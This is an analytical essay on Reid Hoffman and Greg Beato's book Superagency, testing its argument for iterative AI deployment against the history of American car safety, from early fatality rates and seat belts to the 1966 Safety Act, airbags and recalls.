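# Superagency and the car as a precedent for AI: Hoffman and Beato's case for iterative deployment

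## The book, its four camps and its argument from cars

*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* is a book about artificial intelligence by Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, and Greg Beato, a writer on technology and culture. It came out on 28 January 2025. Hoffman and Beato want companies to release AI early to very many people, watch what happens and adjust as they learn. They want governments to base rules on the results. Their evidence is largely historical. People feared the printing press, the power loom, the telephone and the car, and later generations came to depend on all of them. In interviews Hoffman often cites the car, which was dangerous when it first went on sale but which few people would now give up. Whether the car supports the policy depends on how cars became safer and how much AI is like them.

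Hoffman has a large stake in the answer and lists much of it in the book's introduction, which also circulated separately as *The Techno-Humanist Compass*. He donated to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when it started as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, led the first investment round in its for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board until early 2023. He has been on Microsoft's board since 2017, co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2022, and invests in other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock. A biographical note also lists board seats at Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, and Nauto, which sells AI that monitors drivers. Knowledge at Wharton reported that he launched Manas AI, a cancer-drug company, the day before the book appeared. *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* (Goldman, 2025) cites his spokesperson as saying that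 his non-profit foundation holds his shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm and that any gain will go to philanthropy.

Hoffman expects readers to suspect hype. He replies that he invests because he believes AI can do great good, that his involvement has let him see the progress at first hand, and that he watches for dangers because he wants the technology to succeed. This explains where his optimism comes from but can't show that it is right, since someone with purely commercial motives could write the same words. But most of the historical claims, such as when seat belts arrived, concern public events that anyone can check, and his investments have no bearing on whether those claims are true.

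### Doomers, Gloomers, Zoomers and Bloomers

Hoffman and Beato sort opinion about AI into four camps, which a November 2025 review, also titled *Superagency*, summarises. Doomers believe that, in the worst case, superintelligent systems with goals of their own might destroy humanity. Gloomers think this scenario distracts people from nearer harms such as lost jobs, disinformation and systemic bias. Zoomers expect the gains to far exceed the risks. Bloomers, Hoffman's own camp, expect great progress but want developers to proceed with care. In a passage quoted in the review, Hoffman and Beato write that Bloomers are "not unconditionally opposed to government regulation", but think the fastest way to safer tools is to let many different kinds of people use them.

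The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews adds that the Gloomers of *Superagency* "favor official oversight". Hoffman describes them differently when he speaks. In a talk on 30 January 2025, which the Council on Foreign Relations published as *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, he described Gloomers as people who think AI is bound to come, because so many companies and countries are building it, and bound to turn out badly. In a summary of his appearance on the podcast Bankless, they view this "with resignation". To Quartz, he counted people who fear mass job losses or military misuse among the Doomers. The difference matters because people who favour official oversight, unlike those who are resigned, believe that law can change the outcome. Hoffman's spoken descriptions present the Gloomers' position as an attitude rather than a rival policy.

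The four camps have no place for someone who wants everyone to have cheap access to AI and also wants the law to require safety testing before each release. This person is a Bloomer on access but a Gloomer on oversight, and something of a Doomer as well if the tests look for signs that a model might escape human control. The view doesn't fit because the scheme combines two separate questions, how well people expect AI to turn out and when they think somebody should check it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) is a real example of such a mixed view. It favors avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up government, and denies that making AI safer has to slow it down. Hoffman himself departs from his camp on one point, by supporting a check before release. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he urged caution about publishing model weights, the numerical parameters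 that let anyone run and alter a system, because someone could adapt a published model to give advice on making anthrax.

### Agency, superagency and three terms of policy

In his introduction, Hoffman defines agency as "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". Superagency is the gain in agency when millions of people get the same new capability at once, so that each also benefits from the others having it. For example, a car lets its owner travel further. In Hoffman's usual illustration, a doctor with a car can also visit a sick child or grandparent who can't travel, which helps the family even if none of them drives.

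Other people's cars bring the doctor, but they also run people over, including people who have never owned a car. Hoffman acknowledged to Marketplace, in *"Superagency" explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), that driving is among the most dangerous things most people do in their daily lives, and he told Goldman that the car diminished the agency to ride a horse down the street. So his claim has to be that the car gave people more agency than it took away.

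*Iterative deployment* means releasing a technology in successive versions, watching how people use it and fixing problems as they appear. Hoffman takes the term from OpenAI, which uses it to describe how it releases its own products.

The *precautionary principle* is the rule that authorities should restrict a possibly dangerous technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. It has stronger and weaker forms, and much of the dispute depends on which form is being criticised. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, in a white paper that Emotional AI summarises in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, define it as taking anticipatory action against possible harms before there is certainty about them. Hoffman's example in the Marketplace interview illustrates a much stronger form, in which a shopper refuses to drive to the supermarket without proof of "zero chance of anything wrong"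 and so never gets there. His better argument in the same interview is that delay is also dangerous, because only AI will work fast enough to detect a severe pandemic and find vaccines, so precaution against rogue machines raises the risk from disease. One can doubt that only AI could do this and still accept that a cautious regulator has to consider the harm caution may cause.

*Permissionless innovation* is the policy of letting companies launch new products without prior official approval by default. Its best-known advocate, Adam Thierer, made the case for it in *Permissionless Innovation*. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compares precaution to a red light and permissionless innovation to a green one, and says that many hybrids lie between the two.

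Iterative deployment and permissionless innovation often appear together, and the Kirkus reviewer finds both in *Superagency*, but neither requires the other. A drug company tests a new medicine on progressively larger groups of people and adjusts the dose as it learns, but it can't sell the drug until a regulator approves it. A reader could therefore accept everything Hoffman says about learning in steps and still want developers to get permission before moving from one step to the next.

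### The argument as four premises

Put in order, the case from cars runs like this:

1. Technologies that people feared, from the printing press to the car, ended by widening human agency.
2. Manufacturers released cars while cars were still dangerous, and use showed what needed fixing.
3. Rules for cars worked because they answered harm that people had already observed.
4. AI resembles cars in the ways that made this work.

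*Superagency* concludes that developers should release AI early and improve it through use, while governments regulate as harms appear. Hoffman makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, where he wants rules from the start.

Hoffman was arguing from cars before the book came out. In *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'*, Sternlicht (2023) reported his remarks at a conference in December 2023, where he said that society would have no cars today, and be worse for it, if people had considered only crashes and injuries. He also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which required leading developers to share safety-test results with the government. By January 2025 he had included regulation in the comparison, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that iterative deployment worked for cars and "it didn't mean no regulation". He said the authorities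 eventually decided that cars should have seat belts and were right to insist when the industry pushed back. Merely pointing out that cars needed laws therefore doesn't rebut his argument, because he objects to rules that start from imagined harms.

Hoffman prefers rules that measure results. For example, he would charge social media companies according to how many people see a video of a terrorist attack: little or nothing for one viewer, a fee at 10,000 and a larger fee at 100,000. Auditors would check the figures, and the companies would work out how to avoid the fees. He would not order them to delay every video by fifteen minutes in case it shows an attack. The scheme requires a harm that can be counted, and it allows some of that harm to happen.

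Premise 2 contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that cars went on sale while they were dangerous, is not in dispute. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), written for a Senate committee, calls the age of the automobile "an enormous social experiment". The second, that use showed what to fix, has to be checked against the historical record, as does whether anyone then fixed it. Premise 3 is causal. A rule can follow harm and work without working *because* it followed harm, and the same rule might have saved more lives if it had come ten years sooner.

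On premise 4, Hoffman and Beato compare the physical mobility that cars gave people to the mental powers that AI gives them, in a passage KQED quotes. This compares the benefits, but the argument needs AI to be like cars in how things go wrong: the harm has to be visible, no single instance can be too large to recover from, and somebody has to be able to change the product in time. Hoffman knows that the case depends on this similarity. He told Marketplace that "the only real discussion" is whether this time is "uniquely different", and at Wharton he named two differences, that AI is an agent and that the change will come faster than any before it.

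In the January talk, Hoffman's exception covered rogue states, terrorists and criminals who might take down the power grid. In a March interview, PBS's *Reid Hoffman on What Could Possibly Go Right With Our AI Future* (2025), he added "some critical large error" to the harms to avoid, but said a model's false statements of fact could wait for later versions. Hoffman favors precaution for the harms in this exception because nobody should have to go through a disaster to learn from it. He disagrees with more cautious people partly about how many harms the exception should cover.

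### Did feared technologies widen agency?

In his introduction Hoffman cites fifteenth-century "doom-mongers" who said that printing would spread heresy and misinformation and undermine the clergy. They were largely right. Some seventy years after Gutenberg's first books, presses were spreading Luther's pamphlets across Germany, and Hoffman concedes that "nearly a century" of religious war followed printing. Printing was only one cause of those wars, and he is surely right that modern science and medicine could not exist without printing. So premise 1 holds for printing, but over centuries and mostly for people born after the wars. This history does not support the suggestion that early fears were foolish. Hoffman concludes that people should handle such transitions better than they did before, which is hard to do without taking some forecasts of harm seriously.

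The satellite navigation system GPS is a better example of technology widening people's agency, but a worse example of releasing technology first. Hoffman calls AI an "informational GPS", a tool that helps people find their way through medical or legal questions as a phone guides them through a strange city, and the November 2025 reviewer presents GPS as a model of partnership between government and industry. Few people would deny that GPS widened agency. But the American military built it, and the government deliberately degraded the civilian signal for security reasons until May 2000, when it judged that it could release the full accuracy. A defender of Hoffman can fairly answer that the restriction protected military advantage, not the users, and that much of the public benefit came after it ended. That supports eventual openness, but it doesn't support releasing first.

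On page 170 of *Superagency*, according to a reader's essay, *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* (2026), Hoffman and Beato describe a car that locks when it detects alcohol in the driver's blood. The essayist asks whether this is utopian or dystopian. The car takes a choice away from drunk drivers, and from sober drivers whom the sensor misreads, but it gives other people a better chance of getting home safely. On balance it may well widen agency, because people killed in crashes lose all of theirs. But this gain comes from restricting a capability, whereas the gain in the doctor example came from spreading one. Hoffman and Beato evidently see the difficulty, because four pages later, in a passage the essayist quotes, they write that "voluntary compliance, rather than constant enforcement" is key to the social contract. If a car without the lock and a car with it can both count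 as gains in agency, premise 1 gives no basis for choosing between release and restraint.

Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, raised a different objection at the Council on Foreign Relations. He cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues in *Power and Progress* that innovation does not naturally bring broad benefits, and that its gains become concentrated unless political institutions protect the public. Hoffman replied that concentrated wealth is older than industry, and that mass-market technology reaches everybody, so Apple's chief executive and an Uber driver carry the same iPhone. This reply addresses access to the product, but not who profits from it or who decides what it does. Hoffman came closer to Acemoglu's position in the PBS interview, where he said that the industrial revolution needed labour laws and limits on the working week "in order to make that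 work", which implies that the loom did not widen agency on its own.

### A list of successes

The introduction opens with a list of technologies that met scepticism "on their way to becoming mainstays of modern living", so everything on it succeeded by definition. The list leaves out products that people feared and were right to fear. One example from the history of the car is leaded petrol, which the physician Alice Hamilton warned against in 1925 and American motorists burned for decades afterwards. Hoffman supplied two more when he told Goldman that his trust in the market's choices becomes "more challenging" with cigarettes and opioids. Both spread to millions of users, and both work by weakening the user's power to choose.

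Other writers choose different historical examples and draw different lessons. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT and finds a pattern of wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench established firms. The James Madison Institute, in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation* (2026), credits the steamboat and the railroad to a national habit of trying first and regulating later. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) also looks for lessons for AI in the industrial revolution, but starts from its accidents and regulation. Steamboat boilers burst, so a historian can present the steamboat as a triumph or a warning, depending on whether the account starts with the technology or its accidents.

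How much this weakens Hoffman's argument depends on what he uses the list to show. He writes that technologies which seem dehumanizing at first "usually end up being exactly the opposite". To support "usually", he would need to count all the technologies people feared, including the failures. A more modest claim, that early fear is weak evidence of lasting harm, needs much less evidence, and the list probably supports it. The case for the car as a precedent doesn't need the list if premises 2 to 4 hold.

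Intelligence Squared, which hosted Hoffman in March 2025, prints praise for *Superagency* from Bill Gates, Yuval Noah Harari and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. The Kirkus reviewer called the book "largely sophomoric" and accused Hoffman and Beato of oversimplification and hasty generalization. The reviewer's main example is a passage that likens regulating language models to laws against robbery and to the licensing of doctors and lawyers, domains with quite different risks. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University criticized the book's policy in *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, where he reversed its subtitle to ask what could possibly go wrong as people prise "the guardrails of responsibility" off AI. *Designing the technological futures we aspire to*, a companion piece from his initiative, calls for asking the critical questions "before it's too late". This argument is stronger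 against leaving companies free to launch what they like than against Hoffman's stated position in 2025, which includes safety plans, audits and mandatory seat belts, though a real disagreement about timing remains.

Hoffman told Marketplace that, while writing, he asked AI systems to criticise the draft as a historian of technology would, and got back the criticism that he was being too simple about the steam engine. He answered that he was "just trying to make my point", and that a historian would write 400 or 800 pages on the steam engine, while he had four. Brevity excuses missing detail, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out a cause. Causes matter in the car example because premises 2 and 3 are claims about who made the car safer and why they did it.

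## How cars became safer before federal rules, to 1966

The best evidence that release and use made cars safer (premise 2) is the fall in the fatality rate, the number of road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) puts the rate at 24.08 in 1921 and 4.92 in 1961, a fall of 80% in forty years. During that time, the federal government set no safety standards for the cars people bought. The rate fell by between 23% and 39% in each decade, which suggests many improvements rather than one big invention.

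Chrysler sold a car with hydraulic brakes on all four wheels from 1924, and Ford adopted them in 1939. Cities also improved their streets by trial and error, which is iterative deployment applied to streets rather than cars. According to Collectors Weekly's *Murder Machines* (2014), which draws on an interview with the historian Peter Norton, cities first put posts called "silent policemen" in the middle of junctions to stop drivers cutting corners. Drivers kept running the posts over, so cities often replaced them with low domed lights. Cleveland put up alternating traffic lights in 1914, with a police officer working them by hand, and Detroit painted its lanes with a machine for marking tennis courts.

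The New Republic (1926) reported that three states and fifteen cities cut their road deaths in 1925, while the national toll rose by 10%. Almost all of them had been teaching drivers and pedestrians, widening roads and removing blind corners and level crossings. They included Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and New York State, where a one-year fall is less likely to be luck than in a small city. Learning from use worked, at least where officials were willing to pay for it.

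### Deaths per mile and deaths per head

Americans drove about 17 times as far in 1966 as in 1921. Each mile had become much safer, but traffic deaths nearly quadrupled, and deaths per person doubled.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 | 12.2 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 | 29.4 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 | 19.8 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 | 25.9 |

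The deaths and mileage rates come from the Federal Highway Administration, and the last column divides the same deaths by the population. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, which uses a slightly different count, also puts the peak per head in 1937, at 30.8. Deaths per head fell by a third between 1937 and 1961, so even this measure gives Premise 2 some support. Both rates then rose. The CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999 Motor-Vehicle Safety* reports that the fatality rate rose continuously for five years before 1966, although the Federal Highway Administration's figures dip slightly in 1965.

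Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* summarises research by Itai Vardi of Boston University on how deaths per mile became the usual measure of traffic safety. Early newspapers reported total deaths or told the story of one dead child, and both approaches left open whether cars belonged in cities. The motor trade's publications preferred deaths per mile, which made driving look safer as it spread. In 1924 a national safety conference adopted the measure that the carmakers' trade body wanted. This was deaths per vehicle, which suited the industry just as well because it more than halved between 1921 and 1966. Federal agencies later adopted deaths per mile, and Vardi argues that they did so partly because it showed their programmes working. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, called 1992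 "a very good year for traffic safety", although 39,250 people died in traffic that year.

Deaths per mile is still the right measure of a journey's danger, and people who drive more presumably benefit from it. But it doesn't show how much driving has grown. At the 1921 rate, the miles Americans drove in 1966 would have led to about 223,000 deaths instead of 50,894. The difference isn't a count of lives saved, because people would surely have driven less at that risk. Vardi also objects that forecasts of this kind make the remaining deaths look normal and leave out any policy that would reduce driving.

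### State rules, licences and lawsuits

A company could sell a car without official approval, but drivers faced rules almost from the start. New York City adopted the first American traffic code in 1903. City speed limits were typically 10 miles per hour, and 8 at junctions. State laws commonly required working brakes, lamps and a horn. States also began to license drivers, though most early licences required no test. In *Right or Privilege?*, a history of licensing in California, Pinski (2022) found that motoring groups supported suspending licences because it let them blame the danger on a reckless minority. Most of these rules governed how people drove, and few covered the design of the car.

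The rules also differed from place to place, so the same arm signal could mean a left turn in one state and a stop in another. Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, called the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in 1924 to work out common rules. The New Republic complained in 1926 that the conference had agreed only that a driver with an arm out intended to do something other than go straight.

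Courts gave carmakers a more direct reason to take care. In May 1910 Donald MacPherson, a gravestone cutter, bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady, New York. A wooden wheel collapsed as he drove, and the car threw him out, injuring him. *Unmanageable Risks* (Clarke, 2005) explains that the hickory was defective. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and not inspected it properly.

MacPherson had a contract with the dealer but not with Buick, and under the rule of privity, a person could usually sue over a carelessly made product only if he had a contract with the defendant. Lawyers traced the rule to an 1842 English case, *Winterbottom v. Wright*, in which an injured mail-coach driver lost because the firm responsible for the coach had contracted with the Postmaster General, not with him. New York's courts made an exception in 1852 for a woman who had swallowed belladonna, a poison,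 from a bottle labelled as dandelion extract. The mislabelling put life in imminent danger, and it would harm a customer rather than the druggist who had bought the bottle to resell.

In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court extended this reasoning to cars, and Buick lost. He held that if a product is likely to endanger life when carelessly made, and its maker knows that people other than the direct buyer will use it without testing it, the maker owes those people a duty of care even without a contract.

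Liability of this kind fits Hoffman's argument well, because it requires no advance approval of the product and makes the manufacturer pay for the harm. But it worked much better for wheels that broke than for designs that injured people while working as intended. As late as 1966, in *Evans v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court held that the intended purpose of a car did not include collisions, and that the manufacturer had no duty to design for them.

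### Britain's red flags

Even Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which writers on technology usually cite as a case of real precaution, was partly a response to harm that people had seen and partly a favour to established firms. The Act limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing twelve to fourteen tons, which frightened horses and had already been involved in fatal accidents. Horse-carriage operators and railway companies, which stood to lose business, lobbied hard for the limits.

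Critics blame the flag laws for losing Britain an early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States. The article repeats the charge but says in a footnote that it does not try to prove it. The charge is weaker for petrol cars than for steam carriages, because the law can have held back petrol cars for only about ten years. Benz and Daimler introduced their engines to the public in the 1880s, and in 1896 Parliament repealed the flag requirement and raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour. The new limit was also higher than the one in many American cities, where the industry went on to thrive.

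The article is mainly about Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It finds the same flaw in the bill and the flag laws. Parliament applied rules for fourteen-ton engines to one-ton cars, and the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, although falling computing costs would soon have let equally capable models escape it. The article recommends expert regulators who revise their rules often. It also discusses the American food and drug laws of 1906, under which officials could mostly act only once a bad product was on sale, and concludes that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety "before harm occurs rather than after the fact". The flag laws are good evidence against rigid rules, but much weaker evidence against early rules.

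### Pedestrians lose the street

Before the car, Norton says, an American street was like a busy airport corridor or a crowded park. People walked where they liked and children played there. When a vehicle hit someone, the common law tended to blame whoever was in charge of the heavier or more dangerous vehicle. Cars made this way of using the street deadly. The New Republic put the number of people killed in traffic in 1925 at more than 22,000, of whom 60% were pedestrians and 6,000 were children.

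In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a vote on speed governors, devices that would have kept every car in the city below 25 miles per hour. As premise 2 describes, people had watched the product in use, identified speed as the problem and proposed a change to the product. The motor industry united against the measure, which failed.

Motoring groups set out to change pedestrians' behaviour instead. Collectors Weekly describes how car dealers and motoring clubs popularised the insult "jaywalker", a "jay" being a country bumpkin. One parade featured a Model T repeatedly hitting a clown. From 1928 the American Automobile Association sent free safety lessons to every state school, teaching children that streets were for cars. Hoover's conference, whose biggest participants represented the motor industry, produced a model ordinance in 1927 that let pedestrians cross only at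 crosswalks or when there was no traffic. Cities across the country adopted it.

In Hoffman's terms, drivers gained agency and pedestrians lost it. Many people were both, since by 1926 there were four cars for every five American families. Country people had generally welcomed the car because it relieved their isolation. But children too young to drive lost the street as a place to play, through the same wide adoption that brings a doctor to a child in Hoffman's example.

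Pedestrians' loss of the street also affects how to read the fatality rate. If 60% of those who died in 1925 were pedestrians, then cars were killing about 10 pedestrians per 100 million miles, nearly twice the rate for everyone in 1966. Even if everyone who died in 1966 had been on foot, the drop in pedestrian deaths per mile would explain two-fifths of the fall in the fatality rate since 1925. Most of the dead in 1966 were in vehicles, so the true share was larger. Better brakes and traffic lights must have saved some of these pedestrians. Others survived because they stayed out of the road, which lowered the fatality rate without making driving safer.

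### Seat belts and the 1956 Ford

The people inside cars had gained less. Much of what researchers learned about protecting them came from aviation. Hugh DeHaven, who started a crash-injury programme at Cornell University in 1940, was curious about people who had survived falls from great heights and went on to study aircraft accidents. He argued that a vehicle should hold its occupants in place the way good packaging holds its contents. This idea underlies crashworthiness, which is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash.

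Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, dates the first statistically valid collection of data on injuries in car accidents to 1953, when Americans had been driving for half a century. They already had plenty of records of why cars crashed. In the nearly 3,000 accidents that the carmakers' trade body had collected by 1926, the leading causes were speeding, breaking the rules of the road and inattention. But such records don't show what injures people during a crash, and decades of driving did not reveal it until somebody collected data on injuries.

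The Cornell researchers published their first results in December 1954. Ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, although many drivers believed that being thrown clear would save them. Ford then compared 81 crashed cars that had seat belts with 81 that didn't, and found about 60% less injury with belts. The sample was small, though Ford had matched the cars for speed and type of impact.

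General Motors (GM) said it was not persuaded. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that in 1955 called it "unethical" to recommend belts until engineers knew whether they caused injuries. He cited an experiment in which researchers dropped drugged dogs in a cage, with window-washers' belts strapped across their stomachs. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, which never came out. GM was in effect applying the precautionary principle to a safety device. It had some reason for caution, because two-thirds of the 39 brands of belt that Consumers Union tested in 1956 failed minimum standards. But the trade association, under GM's influence, had opposed an early attempt to write a common standard for belts.

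Ford tried to use safety to sell its 1956 cars. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, gave every model stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact, and offered seat belts and padding as extras. Ford spent a third of an enlarged advertising budget on the safety theme. GM had said it would not offer belts, but began to do so in autumn 1955, so competition was making the industry safer without any law. Chevrolet then pulled ahead in sales, and in late January 1956 Ford's management ordered a return to styling and performance. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety.

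The industry concluded from the campaign that "safety doesn't sell", and The Henry Ford museum's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* also says that it did not increase sales. Ronan disputes that conclusion. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. One buyer in seven ordered seat belts, far more than Ford had expected. Chevrolet had restyled its car that year, while Ford had hardly changed its own. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold 200,000 extra cars.

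These figures are good evidence that the safety campaign did not ruin Ford's sales. They don't show that it raised sales, since nobody can separate its effect from that of the styling, and six in seven buyers went without seat belts. Some critics, including Ralph Nader, alleged that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes was bad for the whole industry. If so, the campaign was not a fair test of what customers wanted.

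Either way, one company's decision about its advertising stalled the spread of seat belts, whose value researchers had already established. Ronan estimates that the decision delayed action on car safety by almost a decade. Belts would not have saved everyone who died in those years, because many drivers would have left them unfastened. When Nash, a smaller carmaker, put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949, it found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. McNamara had warned colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not act, and Ronan thinks Ford's retreat may have helped bring about government intervention.

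## Federal car safety rules since 1966 and what they achieved

Congress could have acted on car design ten years before it did. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) recounts that late in 1955 the American Medical Association urged the President to seek a law creating a national body to regulate car manufacturing. A House subcommittee held hearings on traffic safety in 1956, but they received little press coverage. The subcommittee's chairman, Kenneth Roberts, spent years on a bill that set safety requirements only for cars the government bought. Congress did not pass it until 1964, when road deaths were already climbing fast.

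These dates matter to premise 3, that car rules worked because they responded to harm people had already observed. Researchers had evidence for seat belts and stronger door latches by 1955, which raises the question of what waiting longer achieved.

### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 Act

The case for regulating the car instead of the driver came largely from public health. William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, and his colleague James Goddard argued in 1962 that injuries come from a "second collision", when the people in a car hit its interior. A driver's mistake may cause the crash, but the car's design greatly affects who survives it. Haddon also believed that protection works best when people don't have to do anything to use it, which later led him to favour airbags.

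Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, took the argument to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He attacked General Motors' Corvair, which he said tended to slide at the rear and roll over. GM hired private detectives to find something to discredit him. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes investigators asking Nader's friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he was anti-Semitic. In March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologised to him at a televised Senate hearing. The Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act 76 to 0 in June, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September.

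The carmakers first offered to write voluntary standards if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. After the scandal, they accepted federal standards and bargained over the details. Congress rejected criminal penalties for breaking the rules. Observed harm alone had not been enough to produce a law. More than 37,000 people died on the roads in 1937 and Congress did not pass a law, and passing one in 1966 took rising deaths, a best-selling book and a blunder by GM.

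The Act required the government to set safety standards for all new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and contain an objective test. It also had to specify performance, such as how much force a steering column may put on a driver's chest, and leave the design to the manufacturer. Carmakers certify their own compliance, so they don't need official approval before selling a new model. Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that Congress also let the government oversee recalls of defective vehicles, almost as an afterthought.

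Mashaw and Harfst believe Congress wanted the standards to force companies into innovations they would not otherwise have pursued. Albaum finds no clear encouragement of this in the record of the debates, although some of the Act's supporters did hope for it. On either reading, the Act combines waiting for evidence of harm with precaution. The evidence came from older cars, but a standard applies to every new model before that model has hurt anyone.

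### Seat belts and airbags

Laws had begun to put seat belts into cars before the federal Act. In 1961, the major carmakers responded to a New York State law by announcing that all 1962 models would have anchorages for lap belts. They made front lap belts standard from January 1964. Federal standards required belts in new cars from 1968. By then, Volvo had been selling the three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, for nearly a decade.

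Most Americans did not wear their seat belts. Lee Iacocca of Ford favoured an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front buckled up. NHTSA opposed it but included it as an option in a proposed rule after Ford executives met President Nixon. Interlocks appeared in 1974 models, and drivers hated them. Congress banned them that year, along with warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds, although supporters thought interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year.

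The airbag took even longer. John Hetrick applied for a patent on a car airbag in August 1952. According to Nader, GM and Ford worked on something similar around 1958 and dropped it. In 1966 Carl Clark, who had studied airbags for NASA, showed a House committee a film of one restraining a dummy in a crash. He said engineers still had to develop ways to inflate and deflate it fast enough. Ford and GM later helped with that work but came to oppose any rule requiring them to install airbags.

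By 1970 regulators had written a standard for "passive restraints", devices such as airbags that protect people without their having to do anything. A court struck most of it down in 1972. The Carter administration issued another, and the Reagan administration cancelled that one in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court held unanimously that the cancellation was arbitrary. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's Transportation Secretary, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, but promised to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. The industry, hoping to avoid having to install airbags, campaigned for state belt laws.

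Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, found that those laws led millions of people to suddenly begin fastening belts that had been in their cars for years. Kahane estimates that car safety equipment saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988. The order for automatic protection also survived, because too few states passed laws that met Dole's conditions.

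Carmakers could also meet that order with seat belts that fastened automatically, but customers preferred airbags, and by the early 1990s airbags were helping to sell cars. Congress made them compulsory in 1991. Passenger airbags then killed some children and small adults, and regulators and manufacturers had to develop less forceful ones.

Albaum had been an insurance executive and a director of an institute that campaigned for airbags, and he makes no claim to neutrality. But his account supports both sides. The government had insisted on airbags, and a danger in them came to light through use, which supports Hoffman's argument for watching and correcting. On the other side, customers came to want airbags only after regulators had spent two decades trying to get them into cars. The evidence on seat belts goes against premise 3. Engineers improved the belt between 1955 and 1984, but the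 basic reason for wearing one had not changed, and most of the benefit came only after a law.

### Courts, recalls and the retreat from rules

Mashaw and Harfst blame much of the delay on the courts. Between 1968 and 1978 NHTSA lost six of the ten lawsuits over its rules, including those over passive restraints and antilock brakes. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology was practicable. That evidence could hardly exist yet, since companies could challenge a rule before anyone had complied with it, and NHTSA was trying to require these technologies because few vehicles had them.

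The same courts made recalls easy. NHTSA only had to show that a part important to safety had failed more than a trivial number of times, without explaining the failures or proving that they had hurt anyone. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80, while no major new safety standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. Political appointees slowed work on standards further. One NHTSA engineer recalled that Raymond Peck, Reagan's first head of the agency, kept sending back a proposal for a child-safety hook that cost a dollar per car and asking for one that cost 97 cents.

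The law professor Cary Coglianese disputes this history. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing many rules, and that recalls had not risen after its defeats in court. But by his own count, the average number of final rule documents fell from 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules changed very little. Standards already in force for 1974 models, and later upgrades to just two of them, accounted for about 98% of what federal standards added to the cost of a 2001 car.

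Recalls fit Hoffman's argument well. A company sells a car, drivers discover a fault, and the company must repair it for free. This is iterative deployment backed by law, and courts, Congress and the public have all accepted it.

The weakness of recalls is that few crashes start with a faulty car. A 2008 survey that Congress paid for attributed 2.4% of crashes to the vehicle's condition, and some of those cars were merely old or badly maintained. A recall brings a car up to the standard its maker intended, but it doesn't add an airbag to a car designed without one. According to one statistical model, recalling a particular car model reduces its accidents by about 10%, but Mashaw and Harfst find no demonstrable effect on road safety as a whole. They think letting the industry set the timetable for airbags may well have led to more deaths.

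The judges' demand for proof also resembles Hoffman's preference for rules based on results. He can answer that he wants evidence of the harm, which was plentiful by 1970. That is fair, but it means letting regulators require remedies that nobody has yet tried at scale.

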